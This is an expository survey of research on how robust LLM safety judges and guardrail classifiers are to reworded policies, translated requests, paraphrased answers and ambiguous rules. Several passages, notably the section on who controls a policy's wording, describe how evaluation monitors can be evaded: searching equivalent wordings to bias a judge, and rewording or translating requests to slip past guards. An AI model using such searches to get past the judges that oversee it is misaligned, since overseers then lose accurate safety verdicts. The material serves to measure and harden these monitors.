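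Suppose the airline's refund rule reads: "The assistant must not refund a ticket unless the airline cancelled the flight or the customer asked within 24 hours of booking." With the exceptions moved to the front, it becomes: "If the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer asked within 24 hours of booking, a refund is acceptable. Any other refund is a violation." Both versions allow the same refunds. If the assistant refunds a customer who asked four days after booking, for a flight the airline has not cancelled, a judge should find a violation under either version. But the second version opens with what the assistant may do, and a judge that gives too much weight to the opening might let the refund pass.

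Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six dimensions:

- the force of the obligation (must, should or may)
- the behaviour it covers
- the exceptions
- who has to justify the action
- the default verdict when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk has to be to count as a violation

A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six dimensions unchanged. In the first round 97% passed, and the model redid the others until they passed. For comparison, the model also produced rewrites meant to shift the emphasis, such as from "must not" to "should avoid". The annotators found all six dimensions unchanged in only 30% of those, so they were not simply approving everything.

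Some of the approved rewrites may still not be fully equivalent to the originals. In the researchers' example of synonym substitution, a ban on sharing "private information" without "verified authorization" becomes a ban on disclosing "confidential data" without "confirmed consent". These differ because a court order can authorise a disclosure that the customer never consented to. So some of the flips after synonym substitution could be responses to a small change in meaning.

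### How many verdicts changed

GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 records, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, another collection of agent records. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each. Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, but for 55 of them its output was too malformed to measure the jitter. All four are small, inexpensive models of the sort companies use for automated judging. The researchers later added a much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on 200 records.

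The table gives percentages. The columns from "Syntax" to "All three" show excess flip rates. The next column shows the share of verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, and the last shows the share of flips that were unreasonable.

| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three | Strict to lenient | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 | 18 |
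| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 | 31 |

Three of the four small judges changed significantly more verdicts after rewrites than their jitter explains. The pooled effects are modest, and only Gemini's exceeds 5%, the threshold for practical importance that the researchers set in advance. Moving exceptions had a larger effect, above 5% for all three of these judges. DeepSeek's 9.1% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2% to 14.6%. Weng and colleagues describe exception placement as the worst of the three rewrites for all three judges, but by their figures Gemini was more sensitive to syntax.

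Gemini's true flip rate could be much higher than 7.6%. That figure excludes 153 of its 735 verdicts on reworded policies, which were unreadable even though they came from the 245 usable records. Counting all 153 as flips would raise the rate to 26.6%.

In one of DeepSeek's flips, an agent had retrieved public-health material and republished it in a blog post, which both human labels called safe. DeepSeek also called it safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again after the change of syntax, describing the work as harmless retrieval and paraphrase for education. When synonyms were substituted or exceptions were moved to the front, it answered "unsafe" because the agent had not verified that it was authorised to use copyrighted content. The record counts as clear because the human labels agree. A reader might find the copyright objection reasonable, but it applies equally under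 every version of the policy, and DeepSeek raised it under only some of them.

### How jitter distorts the measurement

GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed almost 7% when it received the identical prompt again. Without the correction for this jitter, it would look quite sensitive to wording.

The correction can also hide real sensitivity. Suppose a judge calls a case unsafe with probability *p* under the original wording and *q* under the rewrite, and its runs are independent. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), while a run of the original and a run of the rewrite disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the first from the second gives

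Δ = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

If the judge never calls the case unsafe under the original wording, *p* is 0 and Δ equals *q*, so Δ captures the whole effect of the rewrite. But if the rewrite lowers the probability of an unsafe verdict from 40% to 10%, Δ is −6 percentage points. The excess flip rate is negative, despite the large effect of the wording, because the judge has become more consistent.

One remedy is to repeat the reworded prompt as well and subtract the average of the two jitter rates. The expected result is then (*p* − *q*)², which is 9% in this example and cannot be negative. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applies a correction of this kind to 25 judges that evaluated 880 items under two differently worded instructions. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, from 3.4 percentage points for choosing the more relevant of two passages to 18.1 for rating a summary's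 coherence from one to five.

Even this correction fails when a judge often contradicts itself, because rewording then has little agreement left to reduce. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less reliable. They therefore do not interpret results from any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. All the judges in the table above meet that threshold.

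Yes-or-no verdicts are probably less sensitive to rewording than numerical ratings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", nearly three-fifths of the effect disappeared. Numerical ratings can also depend on how the scale is numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale while keeping the description of each level, and the change affected every judge it tested to some degree.

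### Do judges follow a real change of policy?

When Weng and colleagues switched from the strict to the lenient policy, the five judges together changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were clearly using the policy text. This real change flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, several times as many as any cosmetic change. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength".

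A judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but change too many of them. The human labels under ASSEBench's strict and lenient standards differ on only a quarter of the records in this part of the test. On the clear records, where the two labels agree, the small judges still changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdicts almost as often on clear records (31%) as on ambiguous ones (34%). The comparison is rough because the judges' policies are not the standards that the human labellers used. But the directional ratio cannot detect this overreaction at all, and a judge that changed every "unsafe" verdict to "safe" would get a perfect 1.00.

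In other experiments, judges barely reacted to a new policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed over 15% of the judges' verdicts but changed only about 5%. When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could evidently apply the new definitions, but tended to use the idea of safety they had acquired in training instead.

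The two sets of results are compatible if a judge can easily become more or less cautious overall but has difficulty redrawing the boundary between safe and unsafe content. In the first experiment, the strict policy told judges to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one told them to lean towards "safe". A judge can follow either instruction without changing its assessment of what is harmful, but Alloula and colleagues required judges to change that assessment. They point out that the earlier result rests on a single strict-to-lenient switch.

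In an extreme case, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the criterion a judge model was given for grading medical answers. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed for only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. Still, a judge like this could do well on a test that rewords the criterion without changing its meaning, simply because the criterion has little effect on its verdicts.

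### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their three principles into one number between 0 and 1:

PIS = max(0, 1 − *S* × (0.4 × Δ + 0.3 × (1 − *R*) + 0.3 × *U*))

Δ is the pooled excess flip rate for the meaning-preserving rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. *R* is the directional ratio, *U* is the unreasonable share of flips, and *S* is a scaling constant, which they set to 5. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Δ is 0.035, *R* is 1.00 and *U* is 0.43:

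- excess flips: 0.4 × 0.035 = 0.014
- wrong direction: 0.3 × 0 = 0
- unreasonable flips: 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.129
- total: 0.143, and 5 × 0.143 = 0.715

The score is 1 − 0.715, or about 0.28, which the researchers label "unreliable". GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6-sol 0.54 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.47. Gemini scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how its unreadable verdicts are counted.

About 90% of DeepSeek's deduction comes from *U*, the weakest of the three measures. *U* is a share of flips rather than of verdicts, so a judge with four unreasonable flips out of ten gets the same *U* as one with 40 out of 100. It also includes flips that are only jitter. And it depends on the share of clear records in the sample, which was half for GPT-5.4-mini on ASSEBench and two-thirds for DeepSeek. If flips fell evenly on all records and all five rewrites (three that preserve meaning and two that shift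 the emphasis), *U* would be 30% for GPT-5.4-mini and 40% for DeepSeek, even though neither judge would be especially weak on clear cases.

For GPT-5.6-sol, 31% of flips were unreasonable, and that share accounts entirely for its score of 0.54. Weng and colleagues infer that greater capability doesn't remove failures of policy invariance. But the model's excess flip rate was below zero, so rewording had no measurable effect and jitter could account for all of these flips. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on clear cases is still a problem, but careful drafting of the policy wouldn't fix it.

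The excess flip rate on clear records is better evidence because it corrects for jitter. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek and about 6.5% for Gemini, all significantly above zero. For the first three models, the rate on ambiguous records was similar (between 3.3% and 4.0%), so rewording affected clear records about as often as ambiguous ones, contrary to the third principle.

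The researchers concede that moving an exception to the front may make a different duty more prominent, even though the order of clauses has no legal significance in their policy. Excluding those rewrites lowers the unreasonable share from 18–43% to 15–34%. Whether this sensitivity to order is acceptable depends on how the judge is used. Clause order might also sway a human reader, but an airline that moves a clause for readability doesn't expect its refund decisions to change.

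The large gaps between scores come partly from the scale. The researchers chose *S* = 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. With *S* = 1, the best score would be 0.94 instead of 0.70, and the lowest estimate for Gemini would be 0.80 instead of 0.03.

The scores are also unstable. When the researchers later collected new data, DeepSeek scored between 0.45 and 0.48, perhaps because the provider had updated the model. Under a second base policy, built from ASSEBench's own risk categories, DeepSeek scored 0.66, slightly above GPT-5.4-mini. The judges' ranking by excess flip rate also changed. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the four small judges under the first policy (1.1%) and the highest under the second (6.1%), while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

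For this reason, Weng and colleagues recommend publishing a Judge Card for the policy actually in use. The card lists the model version, the date of the test, the policy, the records, the number of repeated runs and the jitter. It also gives the result for each principle, the number of unreadable verdicts and the overall score. A reader who distrusts the weights used in the overall score can ignore it and use the separate results.

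### Who controls the wording

Someone who can edit a policy's wording but has no authority to change its rules may still be able to change the verdicts of the model that enforces it. Suppose a supplier builds the airline's refund agent and also drafts the policy that a safety judge will use to assess it. The supplier could try several equivalent versions and submit the one under which the agent looks best. A lawyer who compared that version with the original would find the same obligations, exceptions and thresholds in both.

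The rates in the table probably understate what such a search could achieve, because the rewrites were not designed to produce any particular verdict. In ordinary editing, flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. If a rewrite turns 60 of 1,000 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and 40 the other way, 100 verdicts change but the agent's safety score rises by only two points. A supplier who chooses the wording can look for versions in which the flips don't cancel. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, describes an attack in which natural-looking edits that kept the original criteria pushed a judge's preferences in a consistent direction. If developers then use the judge's verdicts as training data, the bias passes into the new model, and restoring the old rubric doesn't remove it.

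Even text with no normative content can push verdicts in one direction. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed 21 of 200 verdicts, 16 of them from "safe" to "unsafe". Jitter may explain many of the flips, but it wouldn't normally produce such a lopsided split. An agent could therefore fail a review because somebody added a document header.

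These errors matter most where a small difference decides the outcome. In the main experiment, between 2.9% and 7.4% of records switched between pass and fail after rewording, enough to reverse the order of two agents with similar scores. Some organisations may also tie releases to such verdicts. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a procedure that compares a model update with the previous version on a fixed set of tests and then returns "release", "block" or "escalate". It requires a declared judge policy, which at least prevents anyone from changing the wording between the two versions. But if the declared wording makes the judge miss a type of violation, the judge will miss it in both versions. Wording is only one source of error in these scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, found that the usual ways of validating judges fail to account for how jailbreaks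 and different target models alter the text to be judged.

An organisation can reduce the influence of wording by converting the policy into a fixed scoring specification before judging starts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that such a system, which also adjusts the scores afterwards, was generally robust to rewording and reordering, though its advantage was smaller where the original rubric was short and simple. Converting the policy involves interpreting it, so someone has to check the conversion.

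Another option is to use several judges and take the majority verdict. The small judges in the main experiment mostly flipped on different records, with an overlap below 20% for every pair. If three judges agree on a clear case and each has an independent 5% chance of flipping after a rewrite, the majority verdict changes only about 0.7% of the time. Real judges share training data and tendencies, so the benefit would be smaller. A cheaper version is to run one judge on two or three equivalent wordings and send any case with conflicting verdicts to a person. This requires extra calls and doesn't catch cases that the judge gets wrong under every wording.

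## When the judged text is reworded or translated

Everyone who writes to the system chooses the wording of the text it judges, though few people can edit the policy. A customer can ask for a refund politely or angrily, in English or in Turkish. If two such requests *x* and *x′* state the same facts, they have the same intended verdict, *V*(*P*, *x*) = *V*(*P*, *x′*). When the executor allows one and denies the other, exactly one of its verdicts is wrong. A customer whose request is denied can reword it and try again.

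### How surface features get into a classifier

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data. Suppose that data has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and that 10% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones are in Chinese. Then 99% of the Chinese texts are harmful, so the classifier can reduce its training error by treating the language as a sign of harm.

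*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guardrail classifier, describes this mistake. The developers at first translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier then flagged a Chinese sentence about the nice weather with almost complete confidence. Earlier, when trained only on English, the classifier had missed many more harmful requests in translation than in English. The developers now translate each harmful example together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that the classifier cannot infer the label from the language or vocabulary alone.

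Human labels can introduce the same kind of error. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research on hate-speech datasets in which features of African American English correlated with "toxic" labels. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators called a tweet offensive less often when they knew its likely dialect, so part of the error came from the labelling.

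In their own experiment, Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems in eleven languages on two sets of statements. One set was hateful but contained no slurs or insults. The other was harmless but looked like hate speech, for example because the writer quoted an abusive remark in order to object to it. The measure was how often a system ranks a hateful statement above a harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Two larger guards averaged 81% in nine of the languages, compared with 65% for a small one, but in the other two languages all three stayed below 60%. The developers of these guards had built them to screen requests to chatbots, so hate speech was outside their intended task. (Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems of its own.)

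### A test with a placebo

A guard that checks an agent's actions reads the user's request, the record of what the agent has done so far and the agent's proposed tool call, then allows or blocks the call. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether the language of the request affects that decision.

The researchers started with 1,220 recorded steps from simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, of which 352 were unsafe. The steps came from only 58 different user requests. They translated these requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept everything else byte-for-byte identical, including the proposed tool call and the correct label. The guard's verdict should stay the same, because translating a request for a bank transfer, for example, doesn't change the transfer the agent is about to make.

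As a placebo, the researchers added a space at the end of the request and collapsed double spaces. The placebo-adjusted flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after translation minus the share that change after the placebo. It resembles the excess flip rate for reworded policies, except that its baseline includes the effect of a trivial edit as well as jitter. One guard changed 12.7% of its verdicts after the placebo alone.

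Six English rewordings served as a second control. One had typing errors, a language model wrote four in different styles, and a person wrote one. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more verdicts changed than under the placebo. Each range runs from the least to the most sensitive guard in the group, with each guard's results pooled over the rewordings or languages. Some of the larger guards ran in only three of the five languages.

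| Guards | English rewordings | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models (3) | −0.1 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Larger open models (4) | 0.0 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.2 |
| Small general models (5) | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Models trained to judge agents (4) | 1.3 to 3.5 | 2.9 to 7.7 |

General-purpose guards thus barely reacted to English rewording. The largest change, 1.4 points, is an average over six rewordings, and a single rewording could cause a change of more than two points, but every guard that reacted at all reacted more to translation. The language itself probably matters, even though a translation also changes far more of the text than a paraphrase does, because for all but two guards, heavier English rewording flipped no more verdicts than light rewording.

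The guards trained specifically for this job were the most sensitive. Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that the documented training data, prompts and benchmarks for these guards are in English.

Rarer languages had a larger effect. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points in the least affected language and 4.4 in the rarest. The rarest was also the only one in a non-Latin script, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of script. Nobody on the team could read the two rarest languages, so they checked the translations with two judge models and back-translation. They repaired four as a result, including one that had turned "both lunch and dinner" into "lunch or dinner".

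Translation mistakes can look like safety failures. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied chat models' own refusals in ten languages and traced some of the most extreme differences between languages to severe mistranslations. They also found that models are not always less safe in rarer languages. Of 61 model configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, though 16 of those 22 belonged to one model family.

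### Missed attacks and false alarms

A flip rate doesn't show whether a guard has become more lenient or stricter, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger report recall (the share of unsafe steps that the guard blocks) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless steps that it blocks). All the significant losses of recall occurred in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was 7.4 points, in a guard that had caught only 54% of unsafe steps in English. Guards with 12 billion parameters or more had no significant losses, but the false-positive rate of some rose by up to five points. One of the specially trained guards improved under translation, with a false-positive rate of 44% in English and four to eight points lower in the other languages.

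The significance tests probably overstate how significant the changes are, because they treat the 589 recorded agent runs as independent. All of the runs come from the same 58 requests, and a few of those requests account for most of the flips. After one request was translated, a guard blocked 92% of that request's steps, up from 12%. In two other cases, the share of blocked steps for a single request fell from over 90% to under 40%. The overall recall of those two guards hardly changed, so most of the steps they newly allowed were probably harmless. An attacker could still look for a request whose steps are blocked less often after rewording or translation.

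The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed none of its verdicts under translation. It also returned the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers withheld the request. Its verdicts evidently depended only on the agent's record and the proposed call. This protects it against any manipulation of the request and did not reduce its accuracy on this benchmark. But a guard like this would be unsuitable for the airline if a refund is legitimate only when the customer has asked for one, because only the request distinguishes a legitimate refund from an illegitimate one.

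Other guards seem to compare the request with the agent's record. In about 60% of the steps, the record restated most of the English request. Several guards changed more verdicts on those steps, perhaps because a Turkish request no longer matched the English restatement. Others changed more verdicts where nothing restated the request, as if they treated a foreign language as suspicious in itself. The researchers had predicted only the second pattern, so their explanation of the first is tentative. The mismatch also limits how far the rates apply outside the experiment, because an agent that serves Turkish customers might write its notes in Turkish. That would remove the mismatch but give the guard more Turkish to read.

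Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test any defences. They suggest setting separate thresholds for each language, or translating the request before it reaches the guard. Translating adds another model whose mistakes can change the facts, as the lunch and dinner example shows.

### Training a guard to be consistent

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reworded the judged text itself, a chatbot's answer, whereas that experiment kept the judged action the same. It tested six open guards from three families, all fairly old by now. Each guard scores an answer between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as safe. One guard gave 0.98 to a plain apology for not answering, but only 0.41 to a refusal that contained the words "unsafe conversations".

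A small language model wrote the answers, reworded them and discarded rewordings that it judged to have changed the meaning. The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one rewording changed a guard's verdict. This rate was below 1% for all six guards among answers that the guard had confidently called safe (a score of 0.75 or more). It ranged from 24% to 83% among ambiguous answers, and from 36% to 75% among confidently unsafe ones (0.25 or less). The rates for the confidently unsafe group are probably based on few answers, since they include round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

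Some rewordings also changed the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the filter accepted were close paraphrases according to human ratings. A stricter setting raised this to over 90% but rejected more than nine-tenths of the genuine paraphrases. One published example replaces an instruction to let nobody in with one to prevent unauthorised access, and the guard's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. Those two instructions may deserve different scores. The researchers' hand-written refusals avoid this change in meaning. One guard gave each of them an average score above 0.95, yet the score could drop by as much as 0.99 in individual conversations.

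To make the guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos use the rewordings as training data. The method is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no human labels:

1. The guard scores all *n* versions of an answer, giving *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ.
2. The program converts each score to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and uses the quartiles to check whether the scores trail off in one direction.
3. It chooses a common target *t*. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, *t* is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, *t* is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric it is the 40th.
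4. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce *L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*|, the average distance from the target.

Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.49, almost on the boundary. Because the scores have a long upper tail, the method uses 0.25 instead, so training pulls the two high scores down towards the unsafe majority.

The researchers also tried the mean and the median as targets. The mean often produced the fewest flips, but it did so by pushing scores upwards, and accuracy fell. Some guards no longer placed any answers in the confidently unsafe group. The loss *L* permits this, because a guard that gives every answer the same score has a loss of zero. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds the missing constraint with its harmless counterparts, which keep much of the wording of a harmful request but require the opposite verdict.

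With the asymmetric target, the average label flip rate across the six guards fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of human-labeled answers, rose from 66.3% to 67.9%. The paper's headline figure of about 2.5% is the relative gain in accuracy.

The flip rates need some caution because they are averages over the three confidence groups, and training can move answers from one group to another. For example, temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, divides the log-odds by a constant, so it never moves a score across 0.5 and cannot change a verdict. Yet with ShieldGemma, one of the three families, it lowered the flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3% by changing which answers belonged to the group.

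The gains carried over only partly to four styles absent from the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards. Flips among confidently safe answers fell for three guards and rose for the other three. In the ambiguous group, at least 56% of answers still flipped for every guard.

### From natural rewording to deliberate search

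An ordinary paraphrase test samples a few wordings that nobody chose for their effect on the guard. Adding more wordings can only raise the share of cases in which at least one produces a wrong verdict, or leave it unchanged. So if the rewordings preserve the meaning and the errors aren't noise, a test on five of them gives a lower bound on the share that a search through thousands could find.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how quickly this share grows for chat models' own answers. They sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. No form was consistently the most dangerous, and when a single form had a significant effect, it usually made the model safer. But different requests succeeded in different forms, so the share that succeeded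 in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share for the worst single form. Noise is unlikely to explain this increase, because repeating the original wording five times produced no new failures in the two models they checked.

Unlike an attacker, they did not choose the five forms to defeat any particular model. Deliberate attacks can also change the style of a text much more than a paraphrase does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that many safety judges performed close to random guessing when attacks had altered the answers they judged.

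The bound covers only errors that depend on wording. A guard that treats a nine-hour delay as a cancellation in every style and language would pass a paraphrase test. In the translation experiment, one open model with 27 billion parameters changed virtually no verdicts beyond its placebo rate, but it blocked 35% of harmless steps in English and about as many in translation. Consistency training can also make verdicts more stable without making them much more accurate. The flip rate of the smaller ShieldGemma model fell from 35% to 7%, while its accuracy on BeaverTails rose only from 48% to 49%.

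A high rate of matching verdicts can overstate a judge's consistency. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models reworded versions of a chatbot's advice on subjects such as finance and hiring. One judge gave matching safety verdicts on 98% of the pairs. But if a judge calls 98% of answers safe, two unrelated verdicts will match about 96% of the time. This judge scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the rewordings made the advice more cautious or more emphatic, which could justify a different verdict, and the researchers did not subtract jitter. Even so, the 98% mostly reflects how rarely the judge called anything unsafe.

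## Ambiguous rules and the choice of a reading

Measuring the translation gap means comparing the executor's verdict with the policy's intended verdict, but some rules have more than one defensible reading. Suppose an airline allows refunds within 24 hours of booking. A customer buys a ticket on 1 March, moves the flight by a day on 10 June and asks for a refund that evening. The request is in time if "booking" includes the latest change, but three months late if it means only the first purchase. The rule doesn't specify which, so the case has no single intended verdict *V*(*P*, *x*) until somebody chooses a reading.

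The choice also affects security. If changes count, anyone can make a small change to an old ticket and start a new 24-hour period. If the executor counts changes only some of the time, a customer can keep asking until it does.

### How a rule can be unclear

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms, which have one meaning with a blurred boundary. "Booking" is ambiguous here, while "cancelled" is vague, like "tall". An airline that moves a flight by ten minutes hasn't cancelled it, and one that moves it by a month more or less has, but no exact number of hours separates the two cases.

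The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra, where looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary doesn't settle the question. An ambulance raises a further problem, because it is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but keeping it out would probably defeat the rule's purpose.

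A rule has a scope ambiguity when its words are clear but the way its conditions group together is not. Suppose the airline grants a refund "if the airline cancelled the flight or the customer asks within 24 hours and has not checked in". The requirement not to have checked in could apply only to customers who ask within 24 hours, or also to customers whose flight was cancelled. A customer who had checked in when the airline cancelled the flight gets a refund under the first reading but not under the second.

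Rules can also conflict, or combine in ways that nobody planned. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits the policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests. Under the benchmark's airline policy, customers cannot modify basic economy flights, but they can upgrade any reservation to a higher cabin. The policy doesn't state whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. It also allows customers to cancel business flights, but doesn't state whether this includes tickets upgraded to business after purchase.

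The benchmark accepts one answer per task, and seven of its 50 airline tasks depended on gaps like these. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on those seven tasks and 64.5% on the others, while two other models scored about five points lower on the seven than on the rest. But Cao confirmed a gap only where at least one run had failed, so these tasks would score below average even if ambiguity had no effect. The individual cases are better evidence. The policy offers compensation for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The agents mostly treated the change or cancellation as a requirement. The answer key was written without that requirement, and only one of 24 runs matched it. In a different task, GPT-5 read the same list of conditions as limiting cancellations in one run and refunds in another.

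The retail policy also has gaps, but they caused no failures. For example, it allows an agent to call the tool for modifying an order only once but doesn't state whether a failed call counts. The software allows a single attempt, so its developers had in effect already chosen a reading.

### Measuring disagreement between readers

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure how inconsistently a panel of readers applies a rule. If a share *p* of the readers find that a case complies, their disagreement is the Shannon entropy

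*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five readers, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

Five open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters judged chatbot answers from real conversations against 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. The models were least often unanimous on the rule that an answer must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, where all five agreed in only 6% of cases.

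Much of that disagreement probably arises because the researchers turned Anthropic's original principles into absolute duties, and has little to do with the meaning of equality. The originals ask which of two answers supports a value more. Under an absolute duty, when a user asks for a soup recipe, the judge has to decide whether a recipe that never mentions equality breaks the rule. Limiting the rule to relevant conversations would remove this problem. The entropy also doesn't show whether the models disagree because the rule has a defensible second reading or because one of them made a mistake.

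He et al. tested five models on cases in which a literal reading and a purpose-based reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts. Without guidance on which reading to use, all five sided with the purpose-based reading more often on average, although most favored the literal reading on some rules.

### Telling the judge how to read

Courts limit this freedom with canons, rules of thumb for interpreting statutes. He et al. wrote twelve prompts modelled on canons in *Reading Law*, a manual by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The "narrow" prompt tells the judge to apply the words' ordinary meaning without guessing at their purpose, and the "broad" prompt tells it to serve the purpose. Under "negative implication", the judge treats a list as complete, so the refund rule's two grounds would exclude a third, such as illness. Under "surplus meaning", it assumes that every word adds something, and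 under "harmonisation", it reads the parts of a rule as compatible.

The table shows the average disagreement on the five rules that divided the panel most, over 5,000 cases.

| The answer must | No guidance | Best canon | Worst canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 |
| seek only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 |
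| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 |
| avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (harmonisation, broad) | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 |

Nearly every canon reduced disagreement, but a lot remained, and no canon was best for every rule. An organisation that had to pick one canon in advance would usually do worse than the third column suggests.

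It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the canons. The "consistent usage" canon assumes that a word has the same meaning each time a rule uses it. The rule about human control is a single sentence that repeats no important word, so the canon doesn't apply to it, yet disagreement still fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Perhaps any instruction about interpretation pushes the models towards the same answer. A control prompt with an irrelevant instruction would have tested this. Agreement also doesn't show which reading is right, because the panel could unanimously reach one verdict under the narrow prompt and the opposite verdict under the broad one.

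### Rewriting the rule until readers agree

The airline can instead change the text. He and colleagues automated this with one model that acted as twelve readers, one for each canon, and a smaller model that proposed revisions. In the simpler version, the smaller model sees three cases on which the readers disagreed and writes ten revisions. The program keeps the revision with the least disagreement and repeats the process until the improvement falls below 0.01. The other version trains the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

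*r* = 0.8 × (1 − average *D*) + 0.2 × (similarity to the original text)

On the five rules tested, the best revisions cut disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on 5,000 cases that the program had not used for revising. But the same model judged compliance during the revision and in the final test, so other models might still disagree.

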